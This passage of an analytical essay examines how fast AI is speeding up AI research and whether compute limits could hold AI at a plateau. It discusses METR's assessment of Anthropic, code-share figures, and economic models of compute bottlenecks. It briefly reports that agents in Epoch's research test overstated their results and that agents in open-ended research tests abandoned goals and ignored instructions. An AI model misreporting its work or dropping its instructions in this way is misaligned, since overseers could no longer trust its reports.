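self-feedback + (effect of capability on algorithmic progress × effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

In the standard model, self-feedback is 1−β. If doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, the core loop is λ, so the condition is again λ > β.

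The hardest link to measure is how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable. Cunningham and colleagues instead calculate how large the increase would have to be for progress to keep accelerating on its own. They find that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests, would have to raise research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make the company's research at least 15% more productive to meet that threshold.

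Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. They start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Claude, which works out to 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. They think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also say the gain per point has been rising, so an average over the period may understate the gain from the latest models.

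A shortage of human labour, data or compute could weaken the core loop. Compute is needed for training, for experiments and for running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment on the last of these uses, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing gains for longer. The agents' result comes from one run on one task, so it is slight evidence, but it is a direct case of extra AI labour running out of useful things to do.

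Uneven progress could also produce what they call a "growth spurt". Suppose training has two necessary steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cut that step's compute to zero, the total would only halve. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the other step.

Training compute could cause a similar stall. Many past algorithmic gains have been much larger in big training runs than in small ones. If algorithms inherently work this way, a freeze on the size of training runs would eventually stop capability from rising, even with excellent AI researchers. But researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because companies kept making runs larger. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for methods that suit smaller runs. In a note published by METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham say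 they do not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Where the ceiling is

If AI plateaus at the point where it can do every research task as well as a professional, no human-only tasks remain to slow research. H is then zero, so only the efficiency condition is left. Tadepalli's model does not cover full automation, but the efficiency estimate is still relevant because AI of a fixed quality can keep getting cheaper to run. The price-based estimate fits this case best, since it measures running costs at a fixed score. Alone, it would put efficiency returns at about 1.4, though it comes from a small set of models over about a year and a half.

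Tadepalli suggests that governments wanting to slow AI should therefore aim to cut efficiency returns. In the model, a cut of about 6% would rule out an explosion at the central estimate, but at the top of the 95% interval it would have to be about 60%. Either cut would only stop progress from accelerating, and AI researchers would still grow in number every year.

If the ceiling is lower, and people manage to keep it there, human-only tasks put a firm limit on research output, and the limit is tighter when more of these tasks remain. At σ = 0.5, research output can rise to 4 times what people would produce alone if half the tasks are human-only, and to 100 times if a tenth are. With λ at 0.7, algorithms would at first improve up to 2.6 and 25 times as fast, respectively. The limit would prevent an explosion in both cases, but a 25-fold speed-up in algorithms would put great pressure on the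 plateau.

Human-only tasks also tend to disappear. In Tadepalli's model, the advances that make AI cheaper also shrink H. In just 7% of draws, human-only tasks prevent an explosion that efficiency would otherwise allow. To keep H fixed, developers would have to avoid using their better algorithms to build more capable systems. A government could also reserve some tasks for people by law, such as deciding which experiments may run. In the equations, a task AI is not allowed to do has the same effect as one it cannot do. The law would no longer have this effect if the people making those decisions came to approve whatever an AI recommended.

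## How much AI is speeding up AI research in 2026

How firmly people can hold AI at human level depends partly on how much AI research still needs people. METR staff tried to measure this while working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They asked whether Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster, and how much of any speedup came from AI.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on interviews with around 15 employees and internal records of test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse data.

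The main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. These tasks have a clear goal and a result that a program or another AI model can grade, such as making software pass its tests. The team said a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

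The figure of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies across the test questions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.9 may still be right for Anthropic.

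Including models that Anthropic has not released changes the estimate a lot. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the data from public models alone could reflect a single jump, at Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. With the newer internal models included, the faster trend continues after the jump. However, a year of data is a short record, and Anthropic progressed fairly slowly for a stretch before late 2025, which makes any later rise look larger.

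METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, and that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. If the 80% figure is right, other factors alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.2 times the old rate.

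New training methods can also speed up AI progress without any automation of research. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI ability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

Something similar may be happening at OpenAI. On 24 November, METR discussed newly published data on the company's log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word in a text. Log-perplexity has fallen several times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs also lower log-perplexity, so this fall alone doesn't show how much AI contributed.

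METR found that no shortage of compute or data was holding Anthropic back, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes the finding as no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This is weaker evidence against a plateau than it sounds, because Anthropic's compute was still growing, and a company with a fixed supply of chips could run into a shortage that Anthropic has not faced.

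Outside readers can't check the reasoning about bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted it. The company had the right to remove any non-public information, and said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers go faster. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Those estimates matter a great deal to whether a plateau would last, since they would show how quickly software improves apart from growth in compute.

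Anthropic's public figures had been lower. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The central estimate in the private version was a speed-up of just below 2, according to Brinsa, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A government that planned to stop AI at a given speed-up could easily stop it late if it relied on companies' public reports to detect that speed-up.

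### What the speed-up means for a freeze on training compute

If a treaty stopped training runs from getting larger, AI would still improve because algorithms would keep improving. Progress would be slower than before, unless AI had sped up work on algorithms enough to make up for the lost growth in compute.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that effective compute grows through both better algorithms and more training compute. Training compute has not been growing faster, so Cotra estimates that algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.

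Cotra then works back to the research labour required. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and experiment compute stays the same, four times as much labour only doubles the pace of algorithmic progress. Labour therefore has to grow by the square of the factor by which algorithmic progress speeds up.

The table applies this method to METR's range of estimates, using the yearly growth factors from Genewein and colleagues: 3 for algorithms and 3.75 for hardware and spending combined. Given those factors, algorithms supplied about 45% of the old rate of growth. The last column gives the pace of overall progress if training compute stopped growing, as a multiple of the old pace.

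| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in algorithms | Increase in research labour | Pace with training compute frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.55 |
| 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| 1.9 | 3.0 | 8.9 | 1.35 |
| 2.9 | 5.2 | 27 | 2.35 |

Without help from AI, a freeze on training compute would have cut the pace of AI progress by more than half. At a speed-up of 1.9, AI would still improve faster after the freeze than it did in 2024 and most of 2025. A speed-up of about 1.55, well inside METR's range, would offset the freeze.

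These figures use growth factors for the industry as a whole, and Anthropic's may differ. They also depend on AECI scores rising in step with effective compute, and on algorithms continuing to improve at the faster pace even though the freeze might also limit the chips available for experiments. The last assumption looks the weakest, because Anthropic's researchers have never had to work under those conditions.

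A doubled pace also does not mean that progress will keep accelerating. Cotra notes that ideas get harder to find, so AI has to help Anthropic's researchers more each year just to keep progress at its new speed. Cotra therefore puts the current increase in labour at around 10 times, slightly more than the table gives, but considers much more or much less plausible.

So if Anthropic kept using models of today's quality, without running more of them, its progress should gradually slow down. METR's estimate compares two periods, so it cannot yet show whether each new generation of models speeds up progress further.

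### Why Claude's share of the code is not the speed of research

Anthropic's own figures look more dramatic. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to an October securities filing reported by Infobae (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

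The share of code that Claude writes is a poor measure of speed, even for coding. If engineers still write as much by hand as they used to, a 90% share means 10 times as much code in total, and a 98% share means 50 times as much. But if engineers stopped writing code and had Claude write the same programs, its share would reach 100% with no increase in output.

More code does not speed up research by the same factor, because writing code is only part of the work, and the tasks that still need people hold back the rest. People also ask for more code when it is easy to produce. They may have Claude write charts, tests and small tools that nobody would have paid an engineer to make, so the average line becomes less valuable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that an earlier figure, which put output per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 at 8 times its previous level, is "almost certainly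 an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Checking the code also takes time, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

The figures are still evidence of some speed-up. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, considered an eightfold rise in code, assuming each line was as good and as concise as before. Under several standard economic models, coding help alone would then have more than doubled researchers' total output. Others at METR disagree, and the result depends heavily on the assumption about quality.

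Anthropic has also tried to measure research more directly, estimating in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

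Leading a project is closer to research than writing its code, but the share of projects AI leads still measures who does the work rather than how fast it goes. A company could hand a quarter of its projects to Claude because Claude is cheaper, and finish them no sooner. The trend matters for a plateau mainly because it shows how quickly a company can give AI a larger role, which a limit on model size would not prevent.

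Staff estimates of their own productivity are the least reliable evidence. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees voted with emoji and said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated the answers as very loose evidence. It had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options (METR, 2026).

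Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains how large a gain such claims imply when taken literally. A fourfold gain would mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as having all its technical staff work four times as fast, including in meetings. In April, Redwood thought this very unlikely. Cotra's estimate of a roughly tenfold gain by October is close to the Slack polls, but Cotra worked backwards from METR's doubling to get it, so it cannot confirm that the doubling is real.

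Controlled trials have found much smaller effects, though with older tools. METR (2026) timed software developers on tasks with and without AI. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a later study, tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the original group and 4% less for new recruits, though neither result ruled out zero effect. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI tended to drop out of the experiment.

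### Tests of AI working alone

An AI system that helps researchers may still be unable to replace them. In two tests in 2026, AI agents had to solve a research problem on their own.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method and compared their results with those of an effective method that human researchers had recently found. The first two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the human method. After running experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their written reports. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew about the human method, so their scores don't show whether they could have invented it.

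If each round of improvement produced 2% or 15% of what people would have found, AI working alone would improve itself very slowly. Agents that are cheap to run could make up for this by trying many times, but only if something could reliably pick out the best attempt. A training method has a measurable effect, so a company could rerun every candidate and keep the best, although the reruns would use more compute. The exaggerated reports are a harder problem, because agents that build on one another's work would pass the errors on.

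Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on a less precise kind of goal in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave agents each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post by the same team on AI as Normal Technology, describes agents that dropped the ambitious targets on the first day and ignored some of their instructions. The agents had stopped working on the harder question, so better programming would not have fixed the problem.

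This evidence comes from only two papers and one training method, and the models date from mid-2026 or earlier. It is still useful for judging whether a plateau would hold, because the tests covered the kind of work AI would have to do well to improve itself without people. With systems like these, AI research still needs people, and a government could slow progress a great deal by restricting what a few thousand researchers may work on.

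This limit on the speedup would be much weaker at human level, where many proposals would pause AI development, because human-level AI would by definition pass such tests. Agents' failures on them show that today's AI falls short of human level in research, but they can't show how stable a plateau at that level would be.

### Why checkable work speeds up first

METR's finding and the two failures are compatible, partly because METR studied people working with AI. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Suppose a team has 30 ideas a month but only has time to implement the 10 that look best. If AI implements all 30, the team will find improvements faster, even though AI didn't come up with any of the ideas. It will probably find fewer than three times as many, since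 the other 20 ideas looked less promising.

The tests also reward different skills. An agent can attempt a checkable task repeatedly until a program accepts the answer, and developers can train a model on millions of such attempts. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimated that by March 2026, with good supporting software, AI could complete half of a set of easily checked software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years. The tasks that AI could complete reliably were much shorter.

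Open-ended research gives an agent much less feedback. No program can check whether a question is worth six days of work, or whether a disappointing result means the idea was wrong or just badly tested. Epoch's test lies in between, because the agents could measure how well a method worked but still had to come up with it. The agents that tried to speed up NanoGPT's training also had a clear measure of success, but their progress levelled off after the easy gains. Having a number to improve seems to help most when many small adjustments will raise it, and less when progress requires a new idea.

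METR's measure, AECI, has the same bias. It consists of tests with gradable answers, so a company could double its pace on the index without its models improving any faster at research judgement. METR says the link between these scores and wider ability is uncertain. Models are also nearing the maximum scores on existing tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

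Public discoveries have also sped up unevenly. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from August, looks for a change in trend around January 2026 in every source of data that METR could find. Researchers were finding software security flaws much faster and mathematical results somewhat faster. Optimisations, such as rewriting an algorithm to run more efficiently, had not accelerated dramatically. Mathematics has moved much faster since August.

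The result for optimisations is the most relevant to a plateau, because better algorithms would let AI keep improving during a freeze on chips. METR counted only public discoveries, and AI companies have strong reasons to keep better algorithms secret. Anthropic redacted its estimates of algorithmic progress for such reasons. So even if AI had made better algorithms much easier to find, the public record might not show it.

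There are some signs that the gap in judgement is closing. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that compared Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. They matched 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. Choosing one step is much easier than choosing a project, but a project involves a long chain of such choices. METR reported that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

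Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. Repeating such ratings over time could show which tasks still depend on people, which a government would need to know before setting a ceiling on AI's abilities. If the ceiling were a score on tests with checkable answers, AI could reach it while people still made most of the important research decisions. Companies could then keep improving the AI's judgement without changing its score, and it might become able to run research alone.

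## Whether a shortage of computing power for experiments slows automated research

The argument for a capped plateau assumes that AI researchers will still need chips to test their ideas, even once they can work without people. Limiting chips would therefore maintain the plateau only if clever researchers couldn't get around the resulting shortage of experiments.

### Why a million researchers might wait for chips

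Researchers cannot work out on paper how a large neural network will behave, so they train networks and measure the results. Small tests can mislead them. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing a larger training budget between network size and data, which favoured network size. Other researchers found in 2022 that the two should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, calculate that the two rules perform about equally well at the sizes Kaplan's team tested but differ more in larger runs. More experiments of the same size would therefore have done little to expose the mistake.

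Experiments near the size of the best models take a lot of computing power. Suppose a company's final training run takes 100,000 chips for 90 days, and the company has another 100,000 chips for experiments. An experiment at 1% of the size of the final run uses 90,000 chip-days, so the company can run about 400 a year. If it has a million AI researchers, that is one experiment a year for every 2,500 of them. If experiments a millionth the size of the final run were just as informative, each researcher could run about four a year, using nine chip-days for each. The AI researchers also run on chips, which can't be used for experiments at the same time.

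### The formula and its ceiling

Economists describe how two inputs combine with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula. For AI research it is

R = (a·K^ρ + (1−a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is research output, K is compute for experiments, and L is research labour, human or AI. If K and L both start at 1, R does too. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is how much compute matters at that starting point. ρ (rho) controls how easily one input replaces the other, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1/(1−ρ).

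When ρ is below 0, the elasticity is below 1 and fixed compute caps output. As L grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, leaving only the compute term, so R approaches a^(1/ρ)·K. With a = 0.5 and K = 1, the cap is 0.5^(−1) = 2 at ρ = −1 and 0.5^(−5) = 32 at ρ = −0.2. The table shows research output, as a multiple of its starting level, for different amounts of extra labour.

| ρ | Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
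|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

The rows barely differ at ten times the labour, so a company that had already increased its research labour tenfold, as Cotra estimates Anthropic has, would still have little evidence of where its ceiling was.

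The formula also changes the condition for a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work it out for a fixed supply of chips:

- If the elasticity is above 1, labour can stand in for compute, and progress accelerates when returns to research, r, are above 1, as in the standard model.
- If the elasticity is exactly 1, only labour's share of research counts, so r × (1−a) has to be above 1.
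- If the elasticity is below 1, progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute makes up about two thirds of the research input at AI companies. They infer this from spending, assuming that companies in a competitive market pay for each input in proportion to what it contributes. This reduces their estimates of the returns to research by a factor of three, which puts all of them below 1.

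### What companies' spending suggests

The usual estimates of ρ come from other industries. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson reports that economists' estimates run from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings between about 2 and 100. Researchers at Epoch AI had used an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing to argue that a software explosion would soon die out. Estimates from manufacturing may not apply to AI companies, so Whitfill and Wu studied AI companies directly.

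The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 company-years. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Companies should have responded by using far more compute per researcher if one can easily replace the other, and only slightly more if it can't. The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly the ratio of compute to researchers responds to the change in their relative price.

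Whitfill and Wu measured the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in two ways and got opposite answers. When they counted raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, meaning that compute per employee rose about sixfold with each doubling of wages relative to the price of compute. On that estimate, a fixed supply of compute would not cap research output. When they counted near-frontier experiments, meaning research compute divided by the compute in the company's training runs, the elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

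The answers differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Training runs grew so fast that an experiment of a fixed size relative to them became more expensive, and its price rose faster than wages. Meanwhile, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. Buyers who spend more on something as it gets cheaper are using it to replace other things, but if they spend more as it gets more expensive, as households do with heating, they probably have no good replacement for it.

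We can't tell from the data which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of frontier experiments never changed, and that their estimate for frontier experiments could be badly wrong. Denain and Wu's estimate that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 implies a very different ratio. An error in the ratio wouldn't affect the result if it stayed constant, but it would if the ratio changed over the decade.

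The result for raw compute is also sensitive to the choice of data and prices. It drops to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu price compute differently. They call these results qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 implies a ceiling on output. With equal weights, that ceiling would be about 325 times the starting output, which is too high to help a government much.

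The disagreement is about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that if they do, software alone could not cause an explosion, but say it is unclear whether they do. Ho and Whitfill propose finding out by experiment. A company or funder could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare what they discover, or test how well methods that work in small runs carry over to large ones. The second test is harder to arrange because only someone with enough chips for a frontier run can check the results at that scale.

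### Ways to get more from the same chips

Davidson doubts that the economists' estimates apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, and an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure what happens when a firm hires more workers, but automated researchers would get smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be about six times as fast if every employee were as good as the company's best.

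Davidson also sees several ways to stretch a fixed supply of chips. AI researchers could run smaller experiments and extrapolate from them. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so near-frontier experiments have become scarcer, yet algorithms kept improving. This counts against the view that such experiments are indispensable, but less than it seems to, because companies also hired many more researchers over those years, and some of the measured improvement may have come from the growth of the training runs themselves.

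Plentiful labour could also improve the choice of experiments. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said that AI could remove subtle bugs, stop unpromising runs early and put more thought into which projects to pursue. They thought abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times faster overall, but stressed how unsure they were. If those figures were the largest possible speed-ups, they would correspond to ρ between −1 and about −0.23 with equal weights. That is closer to the economists' range than to Davidson's own guess of −0.2 to 0.

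More efficient code also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers and twice as many experiments, K and L double together. Neither becomes scarce relative to the other, so R doubles too, whatever the value of ρ. The condition for acceleration is then r > 1 again.

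Gains in efficiency reduce the computing power needed for experiments on models of a fixed ability. A company trying to surpass its best model may use the whole saving to run bigger experiments. A company that must keep its models at human level doesn't need larger ones, so it could use the saving to run more tests of how to make human-level AI cheaper. A limit on ability alone would therefore leave experiments less constrained by computing power than they are in today's race.

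Some improvements, such as better software around a finished model, need few large experiments. Davidson argues that the CES formula treats research as a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, although a company needs just one route to better AI that isn't short of compute. This is a good reply to the claim that a shortage of compute will stop all progress, but it doesn't show that the remaining routes would lead to large improvements.

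A commenter on Davidson's note raised a more basic objection: nobody knows which input is holding research back today. For a company with all of today's chips and one slow researcher, the formula at ρ = −0.4, with equal weights, would imply that even unlimited research talent could make it less than six times as productive. Real companies have a few thousand researchers and are surely already more than six times as productive as that company. The ceiling therefore depends on the starting point, which the formula doesn't provide.

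Davidson replied that both researchers and compute must still matter, because companies pay enormous salaries for top researchers and those researchers keep asking for more chips. That probably rules out extreme weights, but the ceiling is very sensitive to the weights in between. At ρ = −0.2, it is 243 if compute has a weight of one third, 32 at one half, and about 7.6 at two thirds.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* offers a similar thought experiment. It compares a normal AI company with one that has the same compute but a fifth as many employees, who work 50 times more slowly and include no one as good as the normal company's best. It argues that anyone who expects the slow company to make much less progress should also expect an army of fast AI researchers to make much more. The two cases may not be symmetrical, though, because slow, careless researchers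 can waste nearly all of their chip time, while fast, careful ones can at best eliminate the waste at a normal company.

Davidson puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%, where an explosion means at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on fixed hardware. He thinks the exact value of ρ between −0.2 and 0 will matter little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. In the table, however, it matters sooner. With 1,000 times the labour, research output is already three times as high at ρ = 0 as at ρ = −0.2.

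### Algorithms that pay off only in large runs

A shortage of chips could also slow progress by making good ideas less valuable. Gundlach and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models with and without well-known improvements and measured how much compute each improvement saved.

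Small-scale experiments could account for only a fraction of the gain. The tested improvements together saved less than a factor of 10, and adding published estimates for others still left the total under 100. Because the gains overlapped, a model with all the tested improvements saved a factor of 7.9, not the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that frontier companies often find gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. Six gains of 1.2 times would give a threefold improvement if they multiplied perfectly, but because gains overlap, a company would need more than six.

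Most of the missing efficiency seems to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, over the older LSTM design it replaced grew with compute. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance, 29 times at a better one, and 77 times at the compute that companies used in 2017. The researchers extrapolate that even an early version of the Transformer would have been 352 times as efficient as the LSTM at the compute of 2023. The switch to Chinchilla scaling adds a factor of 3.7. Together, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of the gains the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

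If this is right, a freeze on training compute would also stop part of what analysts count as algorithmic progress, because that part comes from old ideas working better in bigger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the same series of models improves by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM but not at all when measured against a recent Transformer. The familiar estimate that algorithms improve threefold each year may therefore be a poor guide to progress with a fixed supply of chips.

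The extrapolation is long, however, because the largest network in the tests had only 29 million weights. The result is also sensitive to how well the LSTM could have performed with more careful tuning. The study stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, reasoning models and new tests of training data. An algorithm that works better at scale can still show an advantage in small tests. The Transformer was already about 8 times as efficient in a small test, which any competent team would have noticed.

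In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 improvements found in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of the improvements would have been possible even if researchers had been limited to 8 Nvidia H100 chips, or to the amount of compute used to train GPT-2. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

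These two studies can both be right, because Barnett counts improvements, while Gundlach and colleagues measure how much each one saves. If a few large gains matter most, a cap on compute could allow half of all improvements and still block much of the progress. Barnett also finds that the compute used for improvements that needed a lot of it doubled every year, so a cap that would have been harmless to past research may hold back more of future research.

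### How much a cut in compute would slow progress

A compute shortage has the largest effect in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, where time horizons grow in proportion to compute. Experiment compute is the only research input, so adding a million AI researchers would have no effect in the model.

Whitfill and colleagues apply this to OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. AI that succeeds half the time on month-long tasks would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that succeeds 80% of the time would be delayed by seven years. They also tested part of the model on two families of openly available AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms are nearly the same and only the compute differs. Time horizons rose with training compute roughly as predicted, with some levelling off at the top. This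 supports the link from compute to ability, but not the assumption that labour doesn't matter to research.

An appendix to the paper adds human researchers as a second input and finds that halving the growth of compute would still cut the growth of time horizons by about 45%. But the calculation assumes that staff grows 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's did. AI labour could grow by factors of thousands, and the result is weak evidence about that case.

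The AI Futures Project, using a model that includes AI labour, estimates that AI progress would take about six times as long (80% interval 3.5 to 8) at a company that lost nine tenths of its research and development compute, with equal cuts to experiments, automated researchers and training runs. This is the time needed to advance from one level of ability to a much higher one, compared with a company whose compute is frozen at the full amount, so the delay is on top of any caused by a freeze. If going from human-level AI to superintelligence took one year under a freeze, it would take about six years after the cut.

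A tenfold cut in computing power slows progress by less than tenfold. Progress at first falls to a tenth of its old speed, because the company can train only a tenth as much. It then partly recovers as software improvements let each remaining chip do more. The recovery is incomplete because fewer experiments mean slower software progress, and because a company with fewer chips needs better software to reach the same ability, so it has to find harder ideas. If ideas got harder to find extremely fast, the slowdown would approach tenfold.

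The model's precision is limited because it relies on polls of AI researchers to estimate how much experiment compute matters. It also treats experiments as the main limit on research during an intelligence explosion, which is the point in dispute. Someone who agreed with Davidson about ρ would expect a smaller delay.

The effect of a compute limit also depends on when it begins. In one run of the same model, freezing compute at the start of 2027 delays fully automated coding from 2030 to 2039. Freezing compute at the start of 2029 delays automated coding by only about a year, but the step from there to superintelligence still takes roughly three times as long as it would without the freeze. A plateau at human level would by definition begin late, when AI labour is already plentiful.

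### What a cap on compute can do

A shortage of computing power can limit the speed of research without stopping software from improving. The standard growth equation illustrates this, with λ = 0.7, β = 1, a starting pace of threefold a year, and the assumption that AI labour pushes research output straight to its ceiling. If the ceiling is twice the starting level, software becomes about 19 times as efficient in ten years. If it is 32 times the starting level, software becomes about 13 times as efficient in the first year and 125 times in ten. Progress slows in both cases, with neither an explosion nor a plateau. The gains would be smaller if algorithmic progress depends on scale as much as Gundlach and colleagues think.

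A cap on all research compute could probably prevent a sudden leap if near-frontier experiments are hard to replace, but it would be a much weaker barrier if small experiments are enough. It could not stop AI from finding the many improvements that need only a few chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) concludes that even the strictest hardware controls would not be enough to halt progress in language models, and cites DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the frontier despite limits on its developer's access to chips.

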